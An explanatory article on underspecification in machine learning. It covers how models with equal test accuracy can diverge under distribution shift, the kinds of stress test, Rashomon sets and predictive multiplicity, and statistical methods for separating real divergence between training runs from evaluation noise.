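# Stress tests that reveal differences among equally accurate trained models

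## How models with the same test accuracy come to behave differently

A machine learning model is a function from inputs to outputs, such as from a photograph of a mole to a probability of melanoma. A computer fits the model to a set of examples by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Developers usually judge the model by its accuracy on other examples that weren't used in the fitting. Two models can be equally accurate on those examples and still treat other inputs very differently, even when the same code produced both from the same data. For example, language models with similar scores on a standard test can differ widely in how they judge whether swapping a sentence's subject and object changes its meaning. A *stress test* checks a required behavior that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. Stress tests matter most when a model will be used on people or with equipment that the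 original data hardly covered, which is common in medical imaging, hospital records and genomics.

### From data to a trained model

A *pipeline* is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model, including the architecture (the form of the function), the settings and the final check. Each execution of it is a *training run* and yields one model. A neural network's weights start at random values, and the training algorithm works through the examples in shuffled order, changing the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. A single number, the *seed*, fixes these random choices, so a run with a new seed starts from different weights and uses the same data in a different order. Many current pipelines have two stages, each with its own seed. *Pretraining* fits a large network to a broad body of text or images, and *fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller dataset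 for the task at hand.

Developers set some examples aside before training and score the finished model on them. These held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, so the score measures *in-distribution accuracy*. It can show that a model has merely memorized its training examples, but it is a much less reliable guide to how the model will perform on data from other sources. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, such as images from a new hospital or camera.

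In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. They designed the training data so that two rules would fit it perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. Each of the million training strings satisfied both rules or broke both, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same sort.

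The researchers then tried 1,000 strings with equal counts in the wrong order, such as ")(". Most networks fell into two clusters. One cluster accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule requires, and the other rejected most of them. A small third group classified strings by their first symbol alone. The settings explain part of the split, because the networks had one to three layers and those with one layer never learned nesting. But networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed as well as the settings.

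### Underspecification and the set F*

The general statement needs a little notation. Let P be the distribution from which the training data come, and let ℓ(f(x), y) be the penalty for giving the output f(x) when the right answer is y. The *risk* of a model f is its average penalty on P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is simply the error rate. Now let F be the set of all models the pipeline could return, and ε a small tolerance. The near-optimal models form the set

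F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ lowest risk in F + ε }.

Training looks for a model with low risk, and held-out testing confirms that the risk is low. Neither gives a reason to prefer one model in F* to another. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022, circulated from 2020) calls a pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance.

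Differences between models with the same test accuracy are harmless as long as the models agree wherever they will be used. They become a problem when there is a further requirement, such as working equally well with a new camera, that only some of the models meet. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the training pipeline enforces. Whether a model meets a requirement that the pipeline doesn't enforce may depend on the random seed, the order of the data or even the hardware.

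"Equally accurate" always means equal to within a stated tolerance ε, because a finite test set gives only an estimate of R(f) and reruns rarely score exactly alike. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) compiles figures from studies that retrained medical imaging models with different seeds. The standard deviation of the score between runs ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those studies used test sets of fewer than 200 cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect the overall spread to shrink on larger test sets, although the spread within patient subgroups may remain substantial.

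### When the data themselves are at fault

A model can also fail on new data because it relies on a misleading cue in the training data. The cue improves held-out accuracy because the held-out examples contain it too. This kind of failure is called *structural failure*, and it does not result from underspecification.

Surgical ink is the standard example. Clinicians often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink, so ink may appear more often in photographs of melanomas than in photographs of harmless moles. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images. The investigators photographed 107 benign lesions and 23 melanomas, each with and without ink. The network misclassified 17 of the benign lesions as melanoma without ink and 58 with it. When the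 investigators cropped the marked photographs down to the lesion, the number fell to 3. They suggest that ink may have influenced the network's classifications because it was more common in the training images of melanomas.

D'Amour and colleagues treat the ink case as structural. If ink predicts melanoma in the training distribution, a model that ignores it loses some in-distribution accuracy and falls outside F*. Every near-optimal model therefore uses the ink, and every rerun should share the defect. The 2019 investigation did not test this, since it covered a single network and reported no reruns. The remedy in such a case is to fix the data. *DermArtifactDB*, a 2026 dataset, labels ink as one of seven kinds of artifact in public collections of skin images. With such labels, developers can count how often ink coincides with each diagnosis before they train a model.

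Training the same pipeline with many seeds and stress-testing every resulting model helps to distinguish structural failure from underspecification. The stress-test scores are poor and close together under structural failure, but they spread out under underspecification, with some models doing well and others badly at the same in-distribution accuracy. Even one model that clearly passes shows that high accuracy on the training distribution is compatible with the required behavior, so the data did not make failure inevitable.

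Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built a training set of simple images in which the color, shape, scale and orientation of an object each predicted the label perfectly. A network could reach full accuracy with any one of these cues. They trained three architectures from ten random starts each, then tested them on images in which the cues pointed to different labels. In every architecture, predictions matched the color label far more often than the label for any other cue. For two of the three, predictions matched the other cues' labels no more often than the 33.3% expected by chance.

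Such uniform results look just like structural failure, even though nothing in the data favored color. Scimeca and colleagues obtained networks that relied on a less popular cue by training them on images where only that cue predicted the label. A network that has fully learned shape also classifies the original training images correctly, so it belongs to F* as much as any color network does. The researchers argue that solutions based on simple cues fill a far larger volume of the space of possible weights, so a random start is more likely to lead to one. Agreement between reruns can thus reflect either the data or a strong bias in the training algorithm. To find out which, a developer can train a model with the suspect cue made uninformative and check whether it is still as accurate on the original distribution.

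The stage of training at which a cue is informative also seems to matter. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), image networks trained with a highly predictive texture early on often failed later, when texture and object disagreed. Making the texture less predictive at the start reduced or delayed this reliance on texture, but fine-tuning on data full of the shortcut could quickly bring it back. The second stage of a two-stage pipeline can therefore introduce a structural defect that was absent after the first.

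### An epidemic with two futures

D'Amour and colleagues introduce underspecification with a model of only two parameters, where ordinary calculus shows what the data leave open. The SIR model of an epidemic divides the population into shares that are susceptible (S), infected (I) and removed, meaning recovered or dead (R). With a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days,

dS/dt = −βSI, dI/dt = βSI − I/D, dR/dt = I/D.

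Early in the epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the middle equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine little beyond that rate.

One hypothetical disease has a transmission rate β of 0.5 per day and an infectious period D of 5 days, and another has β = 0.4 and D = 10. Infections with either disease initially grow at a rate of 0.3 a day, doubling about every 2.3 days, so early case counts can't be used to distinguish them. But each early case infects an average of βD people, which is 2.5 for the first disease and 4 for the second.

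The height of the peak depends on that product. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dI/dS = −1 + 1/(βD·S). Integrating from the start of the epidemic, where S = 1 and I is practically 0, gives I = 1 − S + ln(S)/βD. Infections stop rising when βS = 1/D, that is, when S = 1/βD. Substituting this value gives

peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD.

| | First disease | Second disease |
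|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Infectious period D, days | 5 | 10 |
| Early growth rate β − 1/D, per day | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| βD | 2.5 | 4 |
| Peak share infected | about 23% | about 40% |

In a city of a million, that is the difference between roughly 230,000 and 400,000 people infected at once. Many pairs of β and D fit the first weeks equally well, and D'Amour and colleagues point out that the pair a pipeline returns depends on the values from which the fitting started. In this example, the early weeks are the training distribution, held-out days from those weeks would be the ordinary test, and the peak is the shifted condition for which people need the forecast.

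Perfect measurements would remove the ambiguity, because S falls slightly from the first day and the two curves are never exactly equal, but realistic noise hides the difference. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, simulated 1,000 noisy records of one epidemic whose true βD was 3 and fitted each by maximum likelihood. The estimates lay close to a line on which β − 1/D is constant, and the implied values of βD ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the records continued until more than half of the simulated population had caught the disease.

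England faced a less clear-cut version of this problem in December 2021, as infections with the Omicron variant of the coronavirus rose. Keeling and Dyson (2024) review the forecasts for that wave and derive a form of the peak formula above that also allows for prior immunity. They report that Omicron's growth advantage was clear from early data, but its severity and generation time were not. One group's projections for the peak ranged from 1,500 to 25,000 hospital admissions a day, reflecting different assumptions about severity and control measures as well as the trade-off between β and D. Keeling and Dyson's synthetic outbreaks show the trade-off more clearly. Admissions in them peaked on day 50, and fits to the first 40 days could reliably recover only the growth rate.

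More data of the same kind may not help either. According to *Identifiability in Epidemic Models with Prior Immunity and Under-Reporting*, if the share of infections reported and the share of people already immune are both unknown, different combinations of parameters produce the same growth rate and the same final number of reported cases. Evidence of a different kind does help. Keeling and Dyson note that estimating the generation time usually requires data on individuals, often on infections within households.

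### One small shift, two networks

Neural networks have far more parameters than the SIR model, and researchers can rarely write down which combinations of parameters the data do not determine. D'Amour and colleagues therefore analyze a simplified network, the random-feature model. The seed sets the first layer's weights at random, and training adjusts only the output layer, which combines the first layer's outputs.

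Two such networks, trained on the same data with different random first layers, have essentially the same error on the training distribution. Shifting the inputs slightly in the direction that most harms the first network raises its error markedly but hardly changes the second network's error. The increase depends on the size of the shift and on the ratios between the numbers of weights, training examples and input dimensions.

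Equally accurate networks may respond differently to the same perturbation because they are most fragile in different directions. A network's most fragile direction depends on its own random weights, and independent random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With 100 input dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them is about 0.1, so a step along one network's most fragile direction moves the input very little along another's. In-distribution error is an average over all directions and comes out the same for both networks.

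This result shows that equal test error does little to constrain how networks behave under even a small shift. But the shift was chosen using the first network's weights, in order to increase that network's error. Shifts caused by a new camera or a new hospital aren't chosen this way, so experiments are needed to find out how often such shifts make ordinary networks with equal test error behave differently.

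### Kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues divide stress tests into three types. A *stratified test* measures performance separately for subgroups, such as patients with different skin types, and so reveals when models with the same average performance make their mistakes on different groups. A *shifted test* measures performance on data that deliberately differ from the training data, such as blurred photographs or images from a camera absent from training. The test using strings of wrongly ordered parentheses was of this type. A *contrastive test* changes one detail of an input and checks whether the output responds as it should. The ink study was of this type because it used images of the same mole with and without a mark.

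The division remains in use. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) applies it to clinical risk models and adds a different kind of check, which tests whether the predicted risk moves in one consistent direction as a single clinical variable increases. Newer methods can also fit more than one category. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) uses a generative model to change one attribute of a medical image, such as the type of scanner, which makes each altered image a contrastive test, and then combines the altered images into a shifted test set. The study compares the results with those on matched real images, which is necessary because a generated scanner change is useful only if it resembles the real one.

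### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew that many different models can be about equally accurate long before the term "underspecification" was in use. Breiman (2001) called this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. He observed that choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression means comparing about 140,000 equations. Many of these typically come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables they make look important. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times from new random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) writes that he noticed only after the large study of underspecification was finished that Breiman had already run a small version of it.

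A *Rashomon set* contains all models in a class whose error is within a tolerance of that of the best model, or of a chosen reference model. Formally, it is almost the same as F*. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) defines the set using error on the training data, whereas *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses error on a test set.

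Breiman worried that if many equations fit the data, we have no good reason to believe any single one as an account of nature. Marx and colleagues focused on the people whose outcomes are being predicted. A problem shows *predictive multiplicity* when models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same individuals. In their smallest example, four linear classifiers each get 75 of 100 points right, and any two of them disagree on 50. On a well-known dataset for predicting reoffending, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of people.

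Predictive multiplicity, unlike underspecification, concerns disagreement on the data at hand. Two models can disagree on a yes-or-no question only where one of them is wrong. If each errs on 1% of ordinary inputs, they disagree on at most 2%, and Marx and colleagues prove a general bound of the same sort. High accuracy therefore limits predictive multiplicity, but it does not limit disagreement on other data. Any two of the parenthesis networks had to agree on about 98% or more of the ordinary held-out strings, but networks from opposite clusters disagreed on most of the wrongly ordered strings.

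A Rashomon set contains every sufficiently accurate model in its class, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing them all is generally intractable. Rerunning a pipeline with new seeds gives a biased sample of this set, because the sample contains only models that the training algorithm tends to reach. Scimeca and colleagues' shape-based networks were in the Rashomon set, but ordinary training runs kept producing networks that relied on color.

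## Building a set of equally accurate models

To find out whether equally accurate models behave differently, a developer needs several that differ in a known way. The developer fixes the training data, the held-out data and the pipeline, chooses a factor to vary, and trains a new model for each value. The developer then removes any model whose in-distribution accuracy falls outside a stated tolerance. The developer must set this tolerance before running the stress tests, because anyone who has seen the scores could adjust it to get as much disagreement as they want.

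### What to vary

The best way to build the set of models depends on the question being studied. In the table below, *dropout* means switching off randomly chosen units of the network during training, and *hyperparameters* are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the size of the penalty on large weights.

| What varies | What the resulting set can reveal |
|---|---|
| Starting weights, data order or dropout | Which models the same pipeline could have returned by chance |
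| Fine-tuning seed | What else could have come from one particular pretrained network |
| Pretraining seed | Whether behavior depends on which pretrained network the developer happened to start from |
| Hyperparameters | Whether equally defensible settings lead to different behavior |
| Architecture | Whether a behavior is tied to one form of network |
| Input features | Whether other variables support equally good predictions |

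Changing the hyperparameters, architecture or input features usually changes the pipeline, so the set then includes models that another competent developer might have trained on the same data. Including them can matter a great deal. For example, no number of new seeds would have made Li and colleagues' one-layer networks learn the nesting rule for parentheses.

### Small changes, full-sized differences

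Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested whether each random source contributes its own part of the spread between runs. They gave each source a separate seed, varied one seed at a time, and trained 100 networks for each source. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, and their baseline network was 90% accurate.

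Researchers separately varied the starting weights, the data order, the random cropping and flipping of images, and the tiny numerical differences that a low-level software library introduces when it runs at full speed. For each source, the between-run standard deviation of accuracy was 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points, and two networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images. Varying all the sources at once gave a standard deviation of 0.26 points and disagreement on 10.7% of images. In a small language model, two training runs disagreed on 17.3% of predictions, whether the researchers varied the starting weights or varied dropout together with other random operations.

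Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would produce this much variation. They changed one weight in the first layer to the next number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, a difference of around 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in their example. After three passes through the data, the altered network was 41% accurate and the original 31%. Both ended near 90%, but over 100 such runs the networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, almost exactly as many as when every random source varied. The effects of the random sources don't sum because any change to the weights, however small, sets off the same amplification.

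A one-bit change had almost no effect on linear models, and on an easy digit-recognition task it produced only about half the usual disagreement. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the paired networks disagreed on 5.14% of images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. The gap was wider after short training, at 7.0–7.5% compared with about 8.5%. Training length may help explain why the earlier studies Jordan reviews reached opposite conclusions about whether starting weights or data order matters more.

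A developer training a network from scratch to convergence can therefore vary whichever seed is most convenient. Fixing every seed doesn't guarantee an identical model, because the low-level library has no seed. The developer has to switch off its variability separately, which reduces speed by roughly 15%. These experiments measured disagreement on ordinary test images, so they don't show that every source of variability produces the same spread on a stress test.

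### Why new fine-tuning seeds are not enough

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers often download one pretrained network and vary only the fine-tuning. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times. Each run started from the same BERT weights but used a different order of examples and different starting weights for a small added classifier.

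Let s be a model's score on a stress test and p the pretrained network it came from. The variance of s then splits into two parts:

Var(s) = E[Var(s | p)] + Var(E[s | p]).

The first term is the average spread among models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. The second is the spread in average score between pretrained networks. Fine-tuning one network repeatedly estimates only the first term. On average, this underestimates the total spread whenever pretrained networks differ in their average score, though an unusually unstable network can produce an overestimate. To estimate both terms, a developer has to fine-tune several times from each of several pretraining runs.

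A shared starting point is likely to matter most on unfamiliar inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, whose analysis Jordan cites, found that in logistic regression, behavior depends more on the starting weights when the new inputs lie outside the range of the training data. In a linear model, each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction perpendicular to all of those inputs. Models with the same starting weights therefore respond identically to a change in that direction, however the developer shuffles the data. Fine-tuned networks aren't linear, but fine-tuning may similarly have little effect on abilities that its data hardly exercise.

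If a hospital has already committed to one pretrained network, the fine-tuning seed is still the right thing to vary, because varying it shows which models the hospital's own pipeline could produce. But the results don't extend to other pretrained networks that look equally good.

### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance can't usefully be finer than the test set allows. McCoy and colleagues' runs all labeled the same 9,815 sentence pairs, and two runs gave different labels on 6.9% of them on average. Let b be the share of pairs that only run A labeled correctly and c the share that only run B did. The difference in accuracy is b − c, and with n sentence pairs its standard error is

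√{[b + c − (b − c)²]/n} ≤ √(0.069/9,815) ≈ 0.0027,

or about 0.27 percentage points. This is an upper limit because b + c can't exceed 6.9%, and it falls short of that if both runs are sometimes wrong in different ways. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so this test set can't resolve a gap of less than about half a point.

A narrower tolerance would accept and reject runs largely by luck. Jordan showed this by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, ranking them on one half of the test images, and checking the ranking on the other half. The top quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. But when Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times on a small paraphrase dataset, runs that did well on the validation data also tended to do well on the test data. Training there was unstable enough to produce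 truly worse models, which a tolerance should exclude.

A large set of models needs a wider allowed gap between scores than a pair does. If 100 runs were equally good and differed only by noise of the size calculated above, the best and worst scores would lie up to about 0.9 points apart on average. McCoy and colleagues' runs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, a spread of 1.2 points. Each run's distance is also better measured from the average of the set than from the top score, which is probably a lucky one.

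Finding no significant difference between two models is weak evidence that they are equally accurate, especially when the test set is small. With 200 test cases and the same 6.9% disagreement, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 1.9 points, so even a three-point gap would not be significant.

An *equivalence test* requires the developer to show that two models are close, rather than assuming so until a difference is found. The developer chooses a margin, the largest accuracy gap that would be unimportant in practice, and declares the models equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within it. (This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) Suppose two of the BERT runs differ by 0.3 points. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the 90% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.74, so the runs are equivalent within a margin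 of one point but not within half a point. To show equivalence within half a point for the same observed gap, the developer would need around 47,000 sentence pairs.

### Looking for divergent models on purpose

Varying hyperparameters and seeds together can find models that ordinary reruns miss. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) did this in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* to build ensembles, which are groups of models that pool their predictions. They tried 100 random combinations of seven settings, kept those that worked well together and retrained them with new seeds. On CIFAR-100, a version of the image task with 100 categories, disagreement within groups of four networks was 1.32 times the error rate, modestly higher than the 1.18 for groups that differed only in their seeds. Because Wenzel and colleagues chose models for their joint performance,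 a developer who uses their method still has to check each member against the tolerance.

Other methods train for disagreement directly. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduce D-BAT, which trains one network in the usual way and then a partner that has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with it elsewhere. The partner needs unlabeled inputs from a shifted source, such as another hospital. For a yes-or-no task, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of "yes" that the original network and the partner assign to an unlabeled input. The partner's training minimizes

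(average loss on the labeled training data) + α × (average of −log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂] on the unlabeled data).

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own predicted probabilities. If both assign 0.9 to "yes", the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.7. If the partner assigns 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.2. α sets how much disagreement counts relative to accuracy on the training data. To keep both terms low, the partner has to rely on a different feature that also predicts the labels.

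Pagliardini and colleagues tested this on images of digits in which color and shape each predicted the label perfectly. When they randomized the colors, an ordinary network was 12.3% accurate, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the better of the two D-BAT networks reached 90.2%. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, D-BAT raised tumor-detection accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabeled images came from that hospital, and to 88.8% when they came from a different one. On photographs and drawings of household objects, it barely changed the accuracy of a single network.

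*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis at about the same time. DivDis trains several output layers, called heads, on top of one shared network and pushes their predictions on unlabeled data toward statistical independence. Training the heads to give opposite answers wouldn't be enough, because a head that always reverses another head's answer relies on the same feature.

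Lee and colleagues' bird experiment shows how much ordinary reruns can miss. The training images contained waterbirds only on water and land birds only on land, so either the bird or the background was enough to predict the label. They then measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. DivDis, using a few labeled images from the new data to choose the better of its two heads, reached 82.4%. An ordinary pair of independently trained networks reached 34.8%, or 36.0% with the same selection step. Apparently neither network in the ordinary pair learned to rely mainly on the bird.

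For small decision trees, which classify by a short sequence of yes-or-no questions, a computer can list every near-optimal model. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents TreeFARMS, a program that does this. Each tree's score is its training error plus a penalty for each leaf, or endpoint, and the program keeps all trees whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best. With ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of questions, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. TreeFARMS avoids checking them all by building trees piece by piece. Once the finished part of a tree scores too badly, the program discards every tree that could grow from it.

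On Monk2, a small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. A standard method that samples trees at random found 488 distinct trees in that time. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) describe a program that lists the trees up to 100 times faster and in order, starting with the best. They point out that users rarely know the right tolerance in advance, and one that is too generous can yield billions of trees. With an ordered list, users can stop when they have enough. Both programs rank trees by their scores on the training data, so the held-out check is still necessary.

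The obvious objection to all these methods is that they may find models the pipeline would almost never return. Scimeca and colleagues' shape-based networks were such models, and most of the 100 million trees probably are too. D-BAT can also produce artificial disagreement. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the method fails when recognizing the shifted data is easier than learning a new feature. The second network can then match the original network's predictions on familiar inputs and give different predictions on any input that looks unfamiliar.

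The objection is decisive if the aim is to estimate how often a pipeline returns a bad model. Only random reruns can provide that estimate, because the share of divergent models in a deliberately built set depends on how hard the developer searched. The objection is much weaker if the aim is to learn whether the training data permit the required behavior at all, since a single passing model is enough to show that they do. A model that almost never appears under the present settings could also become common after a routine update. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* lists the scheme for starting weights and the schedule of step sizes among the choices that developers make for convenience and that can change behavior in use.

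## Measuring divergence and separating it from chance

A developer with a set of equally accurate models has to measure how far they diverge and estimate how far they would appear to diverge by chance if none were really better than the others.

### Scores, disagreements and conflicts

Suppose K training runs have accuracies a₁, …, a_K on a test set of n cases, with average ā. The between-run standard deviation is

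s = √[Σ(aₖ − ā)² / (K − 1)].

The *range* is the highest score minus the lowest. It is easy to understand, but it grows with the number of runs, so ranges are comparable only between sets with the same number of models. If scores follow a bell curve, ten runs span about three standard deviations on average, and 100 runs span about five. Jordan's 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks, trained for 64 passes through the data, had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points and a range of 1.4 points.

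Neither measure shows which cases each model gets wrong. The disagreement rate does, because it compares two models f and g case by case:

D(f, g) = (number of cases with f(xᵢ) ≠ g(xᵢ)) / n.

For a larger set of models, the usual summary is the average of D over all pairs. The table gives three invented pairs of models for a yes-or-no task with 100 cases, of which every model gets 90 right.

| | Same errors | Half the errors shared | No errors shared |
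|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| Only the first right | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Only the second right | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Both models wrong | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Disagreement rate | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Cohen's κ | 1 | 0.44 | −0.11 |

Real networks tend to resemble the middle pair. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image networks on the same data with different starting weights or data orders. The error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Disagreement about as high as the error rate on in-distribution data is therefore not a sign of an unusual pipeline.

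*Cohen's κ*, in the last row, corrects for the agreement that accurate models would reach by chance. If p_obs is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated, then

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

Two models with 90% accuracy have p_exp = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models are equally accurate, κ can be read as the probability that one copies the other's result instead of answering independently. κ is harder to interpret when accuracies differ, because the difference alone limits how high it can be. It is also noisy, and in their simulations the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases.

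Marx and colleagues measure conflict from the point of view of someone about to deploy a particular model h₀. Let S be the Rashomon set with h₀ as the reference model. Then

discrepancy = the largest value of D(h, h₀) for any h in S,

ambiguity = the share of cases for which at least one h in S contradicts h₀.

Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that switching to one other model could reverse. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction depends on the choice of model. In Marx and colleagues' example of four linear classifiers, discrepancy is 50%, but ambiguity is 100% because for every point, at least one other classifier's prediction differs from the deployed one's.

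Using an exact search over linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44% on the reoffending data. A pool of 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalty settings gave a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of only 10%. A set of retrained models likewise gives lower bounds, which adding models can raise but never reduce. Ambiguity can also differ between groups. In a related dataset on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

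Many medical models output a risk rather than a yes or no. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to these models by counting a conflict whenever the estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount.

### How much of the spread is noise

Let pᵢ be the share of all possible training runs that misclassify test case i. Whether a particular run gets the case wrong is then like the toss of a biased coin, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the tosses for different cases are independent, the variance of the error rate on the whole test set is

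(1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

This variance is greater than zero even if every run has the same *true error*, meaning the error rate on the whole distribution from which the test set was drawn. Jordan found that fully trained CIFAR-10 networks behave almost exactly as if they had the same true error and made errors independently on different images. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would be expected to classify both correctly, and 21.83% did.

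A run that is truly better than the others is right more often on many cases at once, which adds further variance. Averaged over the test sets that one might have drawn, the total is

variance of test-set error = (1 − 1/n) × (variance of true error) + (1/n) × (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

The last term is the contribution of the individual coin tosses, and Jordan proves that it makes the observed variance at least as large as the variance of true error on average. Rearranging the equation gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of true error:

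σ̂² = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

The proof requires only that the test cases are independent draws from one distribution. A developer needs only a record of which models got which cases right. With few runs, though, the products computed from the observed shares understate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the developer should multiply each one by K/(K − 1). With ten runs, omitting this correction would make the noise look 10% smaller than it is. The estimate can also be negative by chance, in which case the data give no sign of real divergence.

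For the fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the standard deviation of test-set accuracy was 0.149 percentage points. Noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145, and subtracting the variances leaves an estimated standard deviation of 0.033 for true accuracy. About 95% of the variance was therefore noise. After only four passes through the data, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 and the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52.

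Jordan's fine-tuning runs on the paraphrase dataset show a similar contrast. For the unstable larger version of BERT, the observed standard deviation was 2.24 points and the estimated true standard deviation was 2.08. For a smaller version, the figures were 0.80 and only 0.21.

The share of between-seed variance that comes from evaluation noise depends on both the model and the metric. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates differences between seeds from evaluation noise for agents trained in small grid worlds. Noise made up 16% of the between-seed variance in final success for agents with memory and 37% for agents without. For the agents without memory, it made up 75% of the variance in a measure of learning speed.

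### A shortcut for two-class tasks

In a yes-or-no task, two independent runs give different answers to case i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), because they differ only when one is right and the other is wrong. The noise variance is therefore D/(2n), where D is the average disagreement rate. This is a simpler form of the per-example estimate, and it needs no labels.

Jordan's shortcut replaces D with the error rate:

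noise variance ≈ error/(2n).

A developer can estimate noise, the rate at which two runs disagree by chance, from the error rate of a single run. This depends on *class-wise calibration*, a property that Jiang and colleagues identified. Among all images that 30% of runs label "melanoma", for example, 30% must really show melanomas. More generally, suppose a share q of the runs answers "yes" and the right answer is "yes" with probability q. A randomly chosen run is then wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). Two runs disagree with the same probability, so the error rate equals the disagreement rate.

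Jordan tested the shortcut on 511 two-class tasks, one for each way of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups. The standard deviations it predicted closely matched those observed (R² = 0.996). The usual binomial formula, error × (1 − error)/n, was much less accurate because it treats every case as equally difficult. For a task with k classes, calibration guarantees only that the variance is at least error/(nk).

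As a worked example, take a two-class pipeline with 10% error and a test set of 500 cases. Noise alone gives a standard deviation of

√[0.10/(2 × 500)] = 0.01,

or 1.0 percentage point. If the observed between-run standard deviation is 2.5 points, the estimated real divergence is √(2.5² − 1.0²) ≈ 2.3 points. If the observed figure were 1.1 points, only about 0.5 would remain.

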